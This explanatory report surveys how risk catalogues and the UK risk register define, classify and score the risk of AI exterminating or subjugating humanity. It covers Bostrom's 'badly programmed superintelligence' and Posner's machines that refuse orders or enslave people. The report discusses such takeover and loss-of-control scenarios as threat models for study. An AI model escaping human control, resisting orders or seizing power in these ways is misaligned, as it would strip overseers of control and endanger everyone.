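# Extermination or Subjugation by AI in Catalogues of Global Catastrophic Risk

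## What is a catalogue of global catastrophic risks?

A catalogue of global catastrophic risks is a book, report or paper that lists and compares disasters that could harm people worldwide. Familiar entries include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Since about 2000, catalogues have also included an entry for robots or artificial intelligence (AI) that kill or subjugate humanity, which this report calls the machine entry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists it among the ways intelligent life could end, and the American judge Richard Posner discussed it in a book two years later.

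*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008), a collection of essays by specialists, acknowledges that the items on such a list seem to have little in common and gives two kinds of reason for considering them together. The first is causal. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and disturb the climate, and in many disasters much of the damage comes later, as social order breaks down. The second is practical. Attention is scarce and prevention costs money, so someone has to compare the risks. People who study one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution that makes a different danger worse.

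### Two definitions and a grid

Bostrom and Cirkovic use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion does not qualify. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region escapes it. They set no exact threshold between these levels. By this definition, many global catastrophes have already happened, including the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

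Other sources set different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a disaster catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. *Apocalypse Next* (Davies, 2024), a short book on the economics of these risks, requires permanent and severe loss for the whole planet, which excludes Covid-19 and even a worldwide conventional war. The definition the U.S. Congress passed in 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, gives no number and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

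Existential risk is a narrower category. Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later specified potential for *desirable* development, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves) discusses whether the loss should be understood as one of potential or of expected value. For reading catalogues, it is enough to know that in an existential catastrophe humans either die out or survive with their prospects permanently ruined. The U.S. Code defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction.

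Bostrom's grid shows how the two ideas fit together. It sorts risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster would affect, and by severity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. The 2002 version had six boxes. The larger one that Bostrom and Cirkovic printed in 2008 looks roughly like this, with their examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-generational | – | global catastrophic risks | existential risks |
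| Global | warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu pandemic | ageing (with a question mark) |
| Local | congestion from one extra vehicle | recession in one country | genocide |
| Personal | loss of one hair | stolen car | fatal car crash |

Global catastrophic risks occupy the four boxes at the upper right, where the scope is at least global and the harm at least endurable. Existential risks occupy the extreme corner of that block, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. Most global catastrophes in history were not existential. The Spanish flu, for example, killed people all over the world, but humanity recovered. In 2013 Bostrom renamed the corner's scope "pan-generational", meaning that it covers all or almost all future generations, and changed its severity from "terminal" to "crushing".

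A "terminal" disaster either kills its victims or leaves them permanently unable to live the sort of life they aspire to, as in Bostrom's example of permanent enslavement. Bostrom and Cirkovic suggest that the severity axis could extend past death to a "hellish" column for extreme and lasting slavery or mind control. Machines ruling people forever would therefore be an existential catastrophe, as would machines killing everyone, but ten years of machine rule followed by recovery would not. Bostrom likewise classes a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as a horrible but endurable global risk.

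### What fixes the meaning of an entry

A reader can't interpret a figure such as "AI: 5%" without knowing which event it refers to, how much harm the event must cause to count, what period it covers and whether the probability depends on something else happening first.

A small survey illustrates the first two. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for wars killing at least a million people was 98% for wars of all kinds and 30% for nuclear wars alone, and a catalogue could list either item as "war". The threshold matters even more. For the single biggest natural pandemic, the median was 60% for at least a million dead, 5% for at least a billion and 0.05% for human extinction. The first of these estimates is 1,200 times the last, although the event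 and the horizon are the same.

The probability of a disaster accumulates over the time horizon. If a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Bostrom cites the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. Over a century, that comes to 9.5%.

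The last item is the condition. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another happens. To get the event's overall probability, one multiplies the conditional probability by the chance of the condition, then adds the chance that the event happens without the condition. Forecasts of AI disasters are very often conditional because the disaster requires a machine that may not exist yet. The usual condition is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

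Suppose an invented forecaster, Ruth, is writing at the end of 2026. She thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050 and a 50% chance that someone does by 2100. If it arrives, she gives a 10% chance that it kills everyone almost at once. If it never arrives, she sees no chance of AI causing extinction. Now four people ask her about extinction by AI:

| Question | Ruth's answer |
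|---|---|
| What is the chance if someone builds superintelligence? | 10% |
| What is the chance by 2100? | 50% × 10% = 5% |
| What is the chance by 2050? | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| What is the chance per year, on average, until 2100? | about 0.07% |

Ruth's highest answer is more than 140 times her lowest, even though she has not changed her mind between questions. A careless compiler could classify her as alarmed or relaxed, depending on which row he copied.

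The yearly figure is also misleading because it suggests a steady risk, whereas Ruth believes the risk is zero until superintelligence exists and then comes all at once. Freitas Groff (2023) notes in *AI Reference Classes*, a collection of benchmarks for judging the risk from AI, that many risks, such as asteroids, are properly expressed as yearly rates. Comparing such a rate with a forecast like Ruth's requires a conversion, which adds an assumption about timing that she never made.

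One more term combines probability with severity: expected loss is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do.

### What the machine entry covers

The machine entry covers disasters in which AI systems themselves do the harm, either by acting against people or by pursuing some aim with no regard for them. Bostrom gives an example that involves no hostility under the heading "badly programmed superintelligence". Someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person.

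Such a disaster can end in extermination, where the actions of AI systems kill all or nearly all humans, or in subjugation, where humans survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. Freitas Groff uses a similar pair of outcomes when he gathers his benchmarks, human extinction and the capture by AI of the resources available to humanity. Not every catalogue covers both. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the "total killed by superintelligent AI", so their question did not cover subjugation.

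The entry excludes misuse, where people use AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression and the software may do exactly what they want. Grey and Segerie distinguish misuse from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not want. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus, the catastrophe is an engineered pandemic and the terrorist is responsible. If a government uses AI to watch and control hundreds of millions of citizens, the danger is tyranny, which has its own chapter in the 2008 volume.

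The other is the ordinary accident, such as a self-driving car crash or a faulty system that cuts the power to a region. Grey and Segerie cite a public database with more than 1,000 reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. Such failures can kill people, but the harm stays local and somebody can switch off, repair or withdraw the system. The machine entry involves loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. A disaster of this kind may well begin as an accident, as it does with Bostrom's calculating machine, whose makers gave it the wrong goal. It belongs in the machine entry because nobody can stop it afterwards.

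These categories overlap. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to mix causes, and point out that misuse can produce misalignment if someone corrupts a system's training. They also describe a third group of "systemic" risks, in which no single AI misbehaves but people gradually lose influence as institutions hand over more decisions to AI. The result is subjugation if AI systems end up permanently in charge, even if this happens peacefully, and tyranny if a few people end up in charge of the AI systems. A nuclear exchange set off by a false alarm from an automated warning system would be harder to classify, though most compilers would presumably put it under nuclear war, since the missiles do the killing and people built them for that purpose.

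### Asteroids have a frequency and machines do not

Catalogues list the probabilities of an asteroid impact and an AI catastrophe in the same column, although the two estimates come from very different sources.

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the asteroid figure comes from a simple calculation, which six undergraduates did as a semester project. They simulated five million asteroids, with orbits drawn from a model of the real population, and followed each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a rate of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids wider than 140 metres by mid-2023, about 46% of the total by the average of three estimates, so about 22,800 exist. Multiplying that number by the impact rate gives about 9 impacts per 100,000 years, or one every 11,000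 years. The result is rough because it is based on only three hits, and one more or fewer would have changed it to 12 or 6 impacts per 100,000 years.

Other methods give similar estimates. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024) puts the interval at about 20,000 years for asteroids of this size and 640,000 years for those wider than a kilometre. Nugent and colleagues collect estimates going back to 1941, which range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 per year. Most of the recent ones are close together near the middle of this fiftyfold range.

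Observation can also change the number. NASA's catalogue of asteroids about a kilometre wide probably holds 95% of those that pass near the Earth, and according to Live Science's *'Planet killer' asteroids pose no threat to Earth*, none of the catalogued ones will threaten the planet for at least 1,000 years. Most of the remaining risk from asteroids of this size over that period comes from the few that astronomers have not yet found. Econometricians call a quantity "point-identified" when data can narrow it to a single value. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* applies the term to asteroids because enough data will bring two people to agree about impacts, even if they start with quite different beliefs.

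Even for asteroids, the hard evidence shows only how often impacts happen, and a catalogue of catastrophes needs to know how often they cause mass death. A 140-metre asteroid that falls in the ocean may kill nobody. Bostrom estimates that extinction would probably take a body more than a kilometre wide, and more likely one 3 to 10 kilometres wide. The probability that such an impact would kill a given number of people has to be estimated from models of dust, fire and cold that scientists have had little chance to check.

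Catalogues also lack data for estimating the risk from AI. No superintelligence has ever escaped control, so there are no past cases to count, and there are no harmless superintelligences to sample in the way that astronomers sample asteroids that miss Earth. Bostrom argues that humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and eruptions, which makes extinction from such causes unlikely in the next century, but has no comparable record with new technologies. Bostrom and Cirkovic class AI among hypothetical risks, which arise only if a certain technology appears. They say that analysts of risks without data have to rely largely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement.

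Probability in such an entry means the degree of belief that a reasonable person would hold on present evidence. Bostrom gives the example of a cave that may contain a lion. A traveller who cannot tell whether it does has good reason to stay out, even if the cave is empty. Similarly, some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk at the time, given what people then understood. Ruth's 50% and 10% are probabilities of this kind. Someone with the same evidence could write 5% and 80%, and no record of past events would show which of them was right.

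Bostrom and Cirkovic include these risks anyway, arguing that a list restricted to what scientists can measure would omit many of the largest dangers. They see a continuum between measurable and speculative risks. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, because firm evidence may arrive too late to act on. They add that governments still have to choose among speculative dangers, and give alien invasion as an example of one that no government worries much about.

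## How did robots and AI enter the catalogues, and where do they stand in them?

Machines came onto the list of dangers to humanity from fiction, while nuclear war was added by physicists who had built the atomic bomb. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the first mention of autonomous machines causing a catastrophe to "Darwin Amongst the Machines", an 1863 essay by the English writer Samuel Butler. By the late 1940s, scientists from the bomb project had a journal and a "Doomsday Clock" to warn the public about nuclear weapons, while robots still appeared mostly in novels and films.

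This origin makes the entry harder to judge. Bostrom describes a "good-story bias" in which people find a disaster plausible when fiction has made it familiar, and storytellers prefer disasters with a fight in them. Heroes who beat an army of robots make a better film than a species that dies out without warning. A reader may therefore overrate the risk of a robot war, or may dismiss every danger from machines because it reminds them of one.

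### Asimov, Leslie and Joy

Beard and Torres credit the biochemist and science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov with the first non-fiction book about possible existential catastrophes, *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979). He sorted disasters by how much they destroy. The Kirkus Reviews review of the book lists five classes: changes that make the whole universe hostile to life, events that threaten the solar system, events that threaten the Earth, those that would destroy the human race, and those that would wipe out civilisation but leave a few survivors in misery. Extermination by machines would belong to the fourth class. Subjugation has no obvious place, because people might survive in large numbers in a working civilisation that they no longer run.

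The philosopher John Leslie gave computers their own entry in his list of risks in *The End of the World* (1996). *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, prints the list. It begins with seven risks that people already recognised, from nuclear war to disease, followed by seven natural and nine man-made risks that they often overlooked. "Disasters connected with computers" is fourth among the man-made risks in this second group, just after nanotechnology, the engineering of machines on the scale of molecules.

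That wording could cover almost anything, but Leslie explained what he had in mind in a newspaper article the same year, *The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996). He pointed out that computers help control nuclear weapons, to a degree that the public does not know, and that they run information systems that might fail disastrously. He added that people working on AI often expected computers to overtake humans within a century. Several of them thought it might be good if computers then replaced everybody, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. Leslie thought this was bad philosophy, because it is far from clear that a computer would be conscious and have a life worth living. The abstract of *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) mentions only the last of these dangers, "computers replacing humans entirely".

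Leslie also considered computers the more urgent problem. He called them the main threat "in the near future" and expected "grey goo", a plague of tiny self-copying machines, to take another two or three centuries. Looking at the dangers one by one, he put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at about 5%. He raised it to 40% because of the "doomsday argument", which holds that people should be reluctant to believe they live unusually early in human history. (Times Higher Education reported the book's figure as nearer 30%.) Most of the 40% therefore comes from a statistical argument that doesn't depend on computers or grey goo, so it shows little about how likely he thought either threat was.

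In April 2000 the engineer Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the future doesn't need us" in *Wired*. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that, unlike bombs, copy themselves and can multiply after their makers lose control of them. Joy proposed that researchers give up the most dangerous lines of work. He contributed mostly publicity to the catalogues. The controversy over his article drew attention to several of the risks on Bostrom's own list, as Bostrom notes.

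### Bostrom's list of 2002

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four categories by how humanity loses its future. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly, through an accident or deliberate destruction. In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further. In a "shriek", a greatly enhanced successor to humanity arises but realises only a narrow part of what would have been desirable. In a "whimper", civilisation develops in a way that slowly destroys what people value.

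There are eleven bangs, in rough order of how likely Bostrom thought each was to cause extinction:

1. deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. nuclear war
3. the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans unknowingly live
4. badly programmed superintelligence
5. a genetically engineered disease
6. accidental misuse of nanotechnology
7. something unforeseen
8. physics disasters
9. natural disease
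10. an asteroid or comet
11. runaway global warming

He offered the order as a starting point for discussion and attached no probabilities to individual items, though he thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%. The order is one philosopher's judgement, and parts of it now look dated, since nobody has built the nanomachines at the top of the list, whereas AI has advanced quickly. He explained AI's fourth place only briefly, saying that its makers might give it the wrong goals and that its intellectual advantage might let it annihilate humanity.

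Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, where a machine with faulty goals takes over and carries them out. The same programming error can therefore fall under either of two entries, depending on whether intelligent life dies out or survives in a stunted form. Bostrom also lists a repressive world government, which a small group might set up if it controlled the first superintelligence. In a footnote, he mentions a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever, a possibility fairly close to subjugation that he found hard to fit into any of his classes.

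In another footnote, Bostrom considered the chance "extremely small" that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war. He described the idea as common in the mass media and cited *March of the Machines* (1997), by the British engineer Kevin Warwick, as a defence of it. From this point on, the danger in the catalogue depends on machines far more capable than people, whereas the films show a roughly even fight.

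Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the remedies. He wanted it developed early because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology, and because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually anyway. Beard and Torres place such work in a first wave of research that grew out of transhumanism, the view that technology should greatly enhance human beings. That outlook clearly shapes the shrieks, in which the catastrophe is a disappointing future. It matters less for the bangs, since most people would consider extinction a disaster whatever they think of enhancement.

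A year later the British astronomer Martin Rees published *Our Final Century* (2003), which gave present civilisation about an even chance of surviving to 2100. Rees discussed superintelligent machines but worried more about biotechnology in the hands of terrorists or careless scientists. His estimate combines all causes, so it does not give a separate probability for AI.

### Posner files machines under accidents

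Richard Posner came to the subject from law and economics. The extracts in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, suggest that he worked independently of Bostrom and his circle. MIRI lists more than a dozen earlier writers on the danger from AI whom Posner does not appear to have read. He seems to have known only the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computers would reach human intelligence and then quickly pass it. Posner's apparent independence is only mild evidence that the worry did not depend on one school of thought, because Kurzweil had also prompted Joy's essay and Bostrom cites him too.

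Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) divides disasters into four categories. Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), lists them as natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, unintended consequences of productive human activity, and intentional catastrophes. Posner puts AI among the scientific accidents, with particle accelerators and nanotechnology. He reasons that technology causes these risks and that "slowing down technology may therefore be the right response".

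Posner's outcomes include both extermination and subjugation. *Risky Business*, a review in the magazine *Slate* (Rosen, 2004), quotes his sentence that superintelligent robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us". Posner imagined that they might make the enslavement permanent by using mind control to remove any possibility of revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. He also compared future humans to chimpanzees, for which people today have little use or regard. He argued that a robot would not need consciousness or emotions to be destructive, because careless programming would be enough.

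The word "accident" fits only part of this. Careless programming is an accident by the makers, but MIRI points out that Posner also worried about machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species, which would be closer to a revolt. Bostrom's machine, by contrast, does harm while pursuing the goal it already has.

After describing these possibilities, Posner quickly dismissed most of the risks in each category, according to Parson. He considered earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity too small, and thought superintelligent machines and all-consuming nanomachines would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats. He kept one risk from each category for detailed treatment and cost-benefit analysis: asteroid impacts, an accelerator accident, global warming and bioterrorism.

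Posner's second reason for dropping machines was that the technology did not exist yet, not that he thought them less probable than an accelerator accident, which he kept. In that scenario, colliding nuclei produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that converts everything it touches until the Earth is a hot, dense ball about 100 metres across. Parson reports that most experts regarded this as vanishingly unlikely. One group of scientists put the upper limit at 1 in 500 million per year, and another at 1 in 500,000. Posner presumably kept it because the collider was already running. In the same book, he expected robots with human and then superhuman intelligence "perhaps some day soon", meaning within decades rather than centuries.

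In December 2026 this is a much weaker reason than it was in 2004. Two of the decades have passed, and researchers have made much of the missing advance. AI systems now write software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Nobody has announced a superintelligence, so the threat Posner described has not arrived in full. A sceptic can still argue that the remaining gap is wide, or that very capable machines would do no harm, but those are separate arguments that need their own evidence, because the distance of the technology no longer settles the matter by itself.

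Even in 2004, the risk being decades away was a questionable reason to set it aside. Posner suggested responding to scientific accidents by slowing technology down, which is easiest before a technology exists and companies depend on it. If a catalogue removes a risk because it is decades away, the easiest time to act may pass before anyone examines it. Setting the risk aside would still have been sensible if nobody could prepare without knowing what the machines would look like, and in 2004 that was a serious difficulty.

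Posner drew criticism for discussing the robots at all. Parson thought he kept the futuristic risks in the discussion long enough to show a fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction. Rosen listed the robots among his examples and complained of "a peculiar unreality" in the book, but his main objection was that the figures in its calculations were arbitrary.

### The Oxford volume of 2008

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) has a full chapter on AI by a writer who took the subject seriously. Bostrom and Cirkovic grouped the chapters on particular dangers into three parts: risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. AI is in the second part, with climate change, pandemics and physics experiments. Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biological weapons, nanotechnology and totalitarianism are in the third.

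Posner had classed both AI and nanotechnology as accidents. The Oxford volume separates them, because its chapter on nanotechnology is largely about weapons and the arms races they might start. The division is loose in other places too. Pandemics count as unintended consequences, although human activity is at most a partial cause of most natural diseases, and a nuclear war could begin unintentionally, through a false alarm.

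The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that later became MIRI, wrote the chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He argued that a powerful AI would not care about people unless its designers managed to make it care, but that one with the right goals could help humanity deal with its other dangers. Bostrom had made the second point in 2002, but in a separate passage on policy. Yudkowsky put the two together, which makes AI awkward to list as a risk because, unlike an asteroid, it could also reduce other risks on the list. If a government delayed AI to reduce the risk from machines, it might leave other risks larger than they would otherwise have been.

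### Twelve risks and a range from 0 to 10%

None of these catalogues gave its entry on robots or AI a probability that readers could compare with those of other disasters. Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) gave one in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on global risks. They believed it was the first overview of the probabilities of such extreme outcomes.

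To choose the twelve, they searched the academic literature, looked at what leading organisations were working on and held workshops with risk and finance experts. They left out dangers that people can do nothing about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst. AI therefore had to be a risk that human action could change, whereas Posner had asked whether the technology was close.

They sorted the risks into four classes. "Current" risks already threaten humanity because of its economic and technological development. "Exogenic" risks come from outside human control, although people can influence the damage. "Emerging" risks come from new technologies that might also reduce the current risks. The last class, "global policy", contains one risk, bad global governance.

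Each risk has two probabilities, one for "infinite impact" and one for the lower "infinite threshold". Infinite impact means either the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. The infinite threshold is an impact severe enough to start a chain of events that could lead to either outcome. The probabilities cover the next 100 years, except for climate change, where they cover 200.

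| Risk | Class | Reaches the threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | current | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | current | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | current | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | current | 0.5% | no estimate |
| Global system collapse | current | no estimate | no estimate |
| Major asteroid impact | exogenic | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | exogenic | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
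| Synthetic biology | emerging | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | emerging | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | emerging | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | emerging | 5% | 0.1% |
| Bad global governance | global policy | no estimate | no estimate |

AI is the only risk given as a range, and the only one with the same figures for the threshold and the infinite impact. For nuclear war, the threshold is 1,000 times as likely as the infinite impact, and for a pandemic it is 50,000 times as likely, because survivors could usually rebuild. Pamlin and Armstrong treat AI as nearly all or nothing, arguing that an AI would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and that one able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors. The equal figures depend on this reasoning. If an AI could do great damage and then lose, the figure for the infinite impact should be lower than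 the one for the threshold.

AI's rank in the table depends on where in the range of 0 to 10% the true figure lies. In the last column, the highest figure for any other risk is 0.1%, for unknown consequences, so AI comes first across almost the whole range. At 10%, AI would be 2,000 times as likely as nuclear war to have an infinite impact, while at 0% it would be the least dangerous item in the table. In the threshold column, AI comes first only if the true figure is above 5%. A reader could honestly cite the table for the view that AI is the greatest danger to human survival or for the view that it may be no danger at all.

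Pamlin and Armstrong described all their figures as placeholders for later work to improve. They wrote that AI was the risk people knew least about, and that the only existing estimates came from a small group that included many people with a passion for the subject. Nobody could describe a working AI of the relevant kind or the steps that would lead to it. They also thought data was hard to get because nobody could simulate even a simple version. That last difficulty has since eased, because researchers now have capable systems to test, though none of them is a superintelligence.

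Armstrong's chapter on AI also considers a future in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. No single system would then become overwhelmingly powerful, and many AIs of different abilities would do different jobs. The dangers would be mass unemployment, warfare with AI weapons, and other technologies the AIs made possible. Most of these belong to other entries in a catalogue, so the machine entry covers the most risk if intelligence can grow very far very fast. Armstrong treated that as an open question.

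His survey of the events of 2013 includes a reply to dismissals like Posner's. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, told a large AI conference in Beijing that current research did not seem to lead directly to dangerous AI, but that the time to design safety measures was now. He argued that the work might involve hard philosophical problems and that machines' abilities might improve suddenly. On this view, a risk that is decades away can still need attention now if the precautions would also take decades.

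The Global Challenges Foundation has kept AI in its reports on catastrophic risk. Recent editions concentrate on military decision-making, where the main fear is that automated systems will push armed states into a war or make one harder to stop. This is quite different from the machine with its own goals that Armstrong described in 2015.

### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signers declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

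The statement is a catalogue with three items. Its phrase "extinction from AI" is broader than the machine entry because it could include misuse, but narrower because it leaves out subjugation. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it, which probably explains part of its success.

Posner was a judge, and the other lists came mostly from philosophers, astronomers and writers, but many of the signers of 2023 were building the technology. They would have known about any technical obstacle that made the idea absurd, so their signatures count for something. The signatures show that many experts thought the risk worth ranking with nuclear war, but not how large each of them thought it was. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to want their products to seem powerful.

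The signers compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, on which governments already spend a great deal of money and for which they have laws and treaties. They could have chosen asteroids, which have killed far fewer people in recorded history than either disease or war. The comparison is about how much attention AI deserves, so someone could accept it without believing that the probabilities are similar.

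### What the sorting changes

All the catalogues classify the risk from robots or AI as man-made. Humanity's record of survival therefore offers little reassurance about it, and people could in principle decide not to create it. Bostrom found that human activity produced the top risks in all four of his classes, so being man-made does not distinguish AI from the other main risks.

A division into accidents and hostile acts causes more trouble. Posner and the Oxford volume both treat AI as an unintended danger. That is usually right about the makers' intentions, although Leslie had heard of researchers who wanted computers to replace humanity, and their success would not be an accident. But a planner who read only the heading "accidents" could prepare for the wrong sort of emergency. After a reactor leak or an accelerator accident, the physical process does not adapt to people's efforts to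 contain it, whereas an AI pursuing a goal might respond to countermeasures, as an enemy would.

Dividing risks into present and emerging ones has a different weakness, because the classification changes over time. Leslie saw computers as a threat for the near future in 1996, Posner put superintelligent machines decades away in 2004, and Pamlin and Armstrong still called AI "emerging" in 2015. The "emerging" heading also mixes how new a technology is with how dangerous it is. In Pamlin and Armstrong's table, the emerging risks include several of the highest figures for infinite impact, while the two exogenic risks, which have existed as long as the Earth, have some of the lowest.

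The last choice is whether to treat AI as a separate hazard or as something that makes other hazards worse. Leslie's computers that control nuclear weapons add to the danger of nuclear war. In their chapter on nanotechnology, Pamlin and Armstrong write that swarms of tiny machines become considerably more dangerous if an intelligence controls them. Most catalogues still list AI separately and must then avoid counting the same disaster twice.

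Suppose a compiler sees a 3% chance of a man-made pandemic that kills most of humanity, and that in a third of these cases an AI system outside human control releases the virus. Sorting by weapon puts all 3% in the pandemic entry and none in the machine entry. Sorting by who is responsible puts 2% in the pandemic entry and 1% in the machine entry. Counting the shared cases in both entries makes the list add up to 4%, although the chance of a disaster is still 3%. The definition of the machine entry used here sorts by who is responsible. A catalogue that sorts by weapon will give AI a lower figure, even if its compiler agrees about every event that might happen.

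## How do governments and international bodies rank the risk?

Governments also catalogue disasters to decide what to prepare for, usually in a risk register, an official list of hazards scored by likelihood and impact. Britain publishes one, and its scoring rules greatly affect how any danger that is unprecedented and may be decades away is assessed.

### How Britain scores a disaster

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which came out in July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It contains 95 risks, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government explains how officials assess each one:

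1. They write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the risk after leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
2. They estimate the chance of this scenario within a fixed period. The period is two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, which can change quickly, and five years for the rest.
3. They score the harm from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), looking at people's welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.
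4. They plot the risk on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period. The UK government's *Risk assessments* page gives five bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | less than 0.2% |

A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, gets 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A national power cut also gets 5 for impact, but its likelihood is low.

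Guidance made public by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires departments' scenarios to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. These requirements are meant to stop planners comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

### How the machine entry shrinks

An official who wanted to add extermination by AI to a register of this kind would first have trouble writing the scenario, because there is no precedent or dataset for it. A colleague could reasonably call it one of the "highly unlikely extremes" that the method leaves out. The official would probably choose a smaller scenario with better evidence, such as a cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. But the register already has entries for cyberattacks, so the new scenario would be placed under those, and extermination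 would be left out before anyone estimated its probability.

If the scenario is kept, the short horizon reduces its likelihood. Ruth, the invented forecaster, gave a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2050 and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it arrives. If her 20% is spread evenly over the 24 years from the end of 2026, about 4.2% falls in the first five. A tenth of that is 0.42%, which scores 2. If the official classifies AI as a malicious risk rather than an accidental one, the horizon drops to two years and the figure to 0.17%, which scores 1. Neither score reflects the 5% chance that Ruth gives the scenario by 2100.

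The highest impact score is 5, which a pandemic from which the country recovers would receive, so the death of everyone in Britain could not score higher. Deaths elsewhere would count for little, because the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* focuses mainly on domestic harm, even when the event happens abroad. Extermination by AI would therefore rank below a pandemic, because it would have the same impact score and a lower likelihood. The lowest likelihood band also has no lower limit, so it would include both a danger with a 0.17% chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

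These rules are sensible for an emergency planner. The government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. A hospital can use a backup generator whatever caused the power cut, but it is much less clear what it could do about a superintelligence. If a register has no scenario for loss of control, that may only mean that the danger did not fit the rules, so it would be a mistake to read the omission as an estimate of the risk.

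### Where Britain put AI

AI first appeared in the British register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The government now treats it mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antibiotic resistance are also chronic risks. The events on the matrix are "acute" risks, which happen at a definite time and need an emergency response.

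The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks and gives none of them a likelihood score. It explains that probabilistic assessment is less effective for lasting, systemic problems, and describes current evidence and possible futures instead. The lack of a score does not mean that officials consider a risk unimportant, since climate change has no score either. However, it does mean that readers cannot compare AI with a pandemic by their positions on the risk matrix.

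The entry on AI focuses on the most capable systems. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs, help with designing biological weapons, and the possibility of an arms race between countries. These are misuse, ordinary failures and social disruption, and the entry does not mention loss of control. That omission is a little strange, because a gradual handover of decisions to machines would fit the definition of a chronic risk better than it fits most other official categories.

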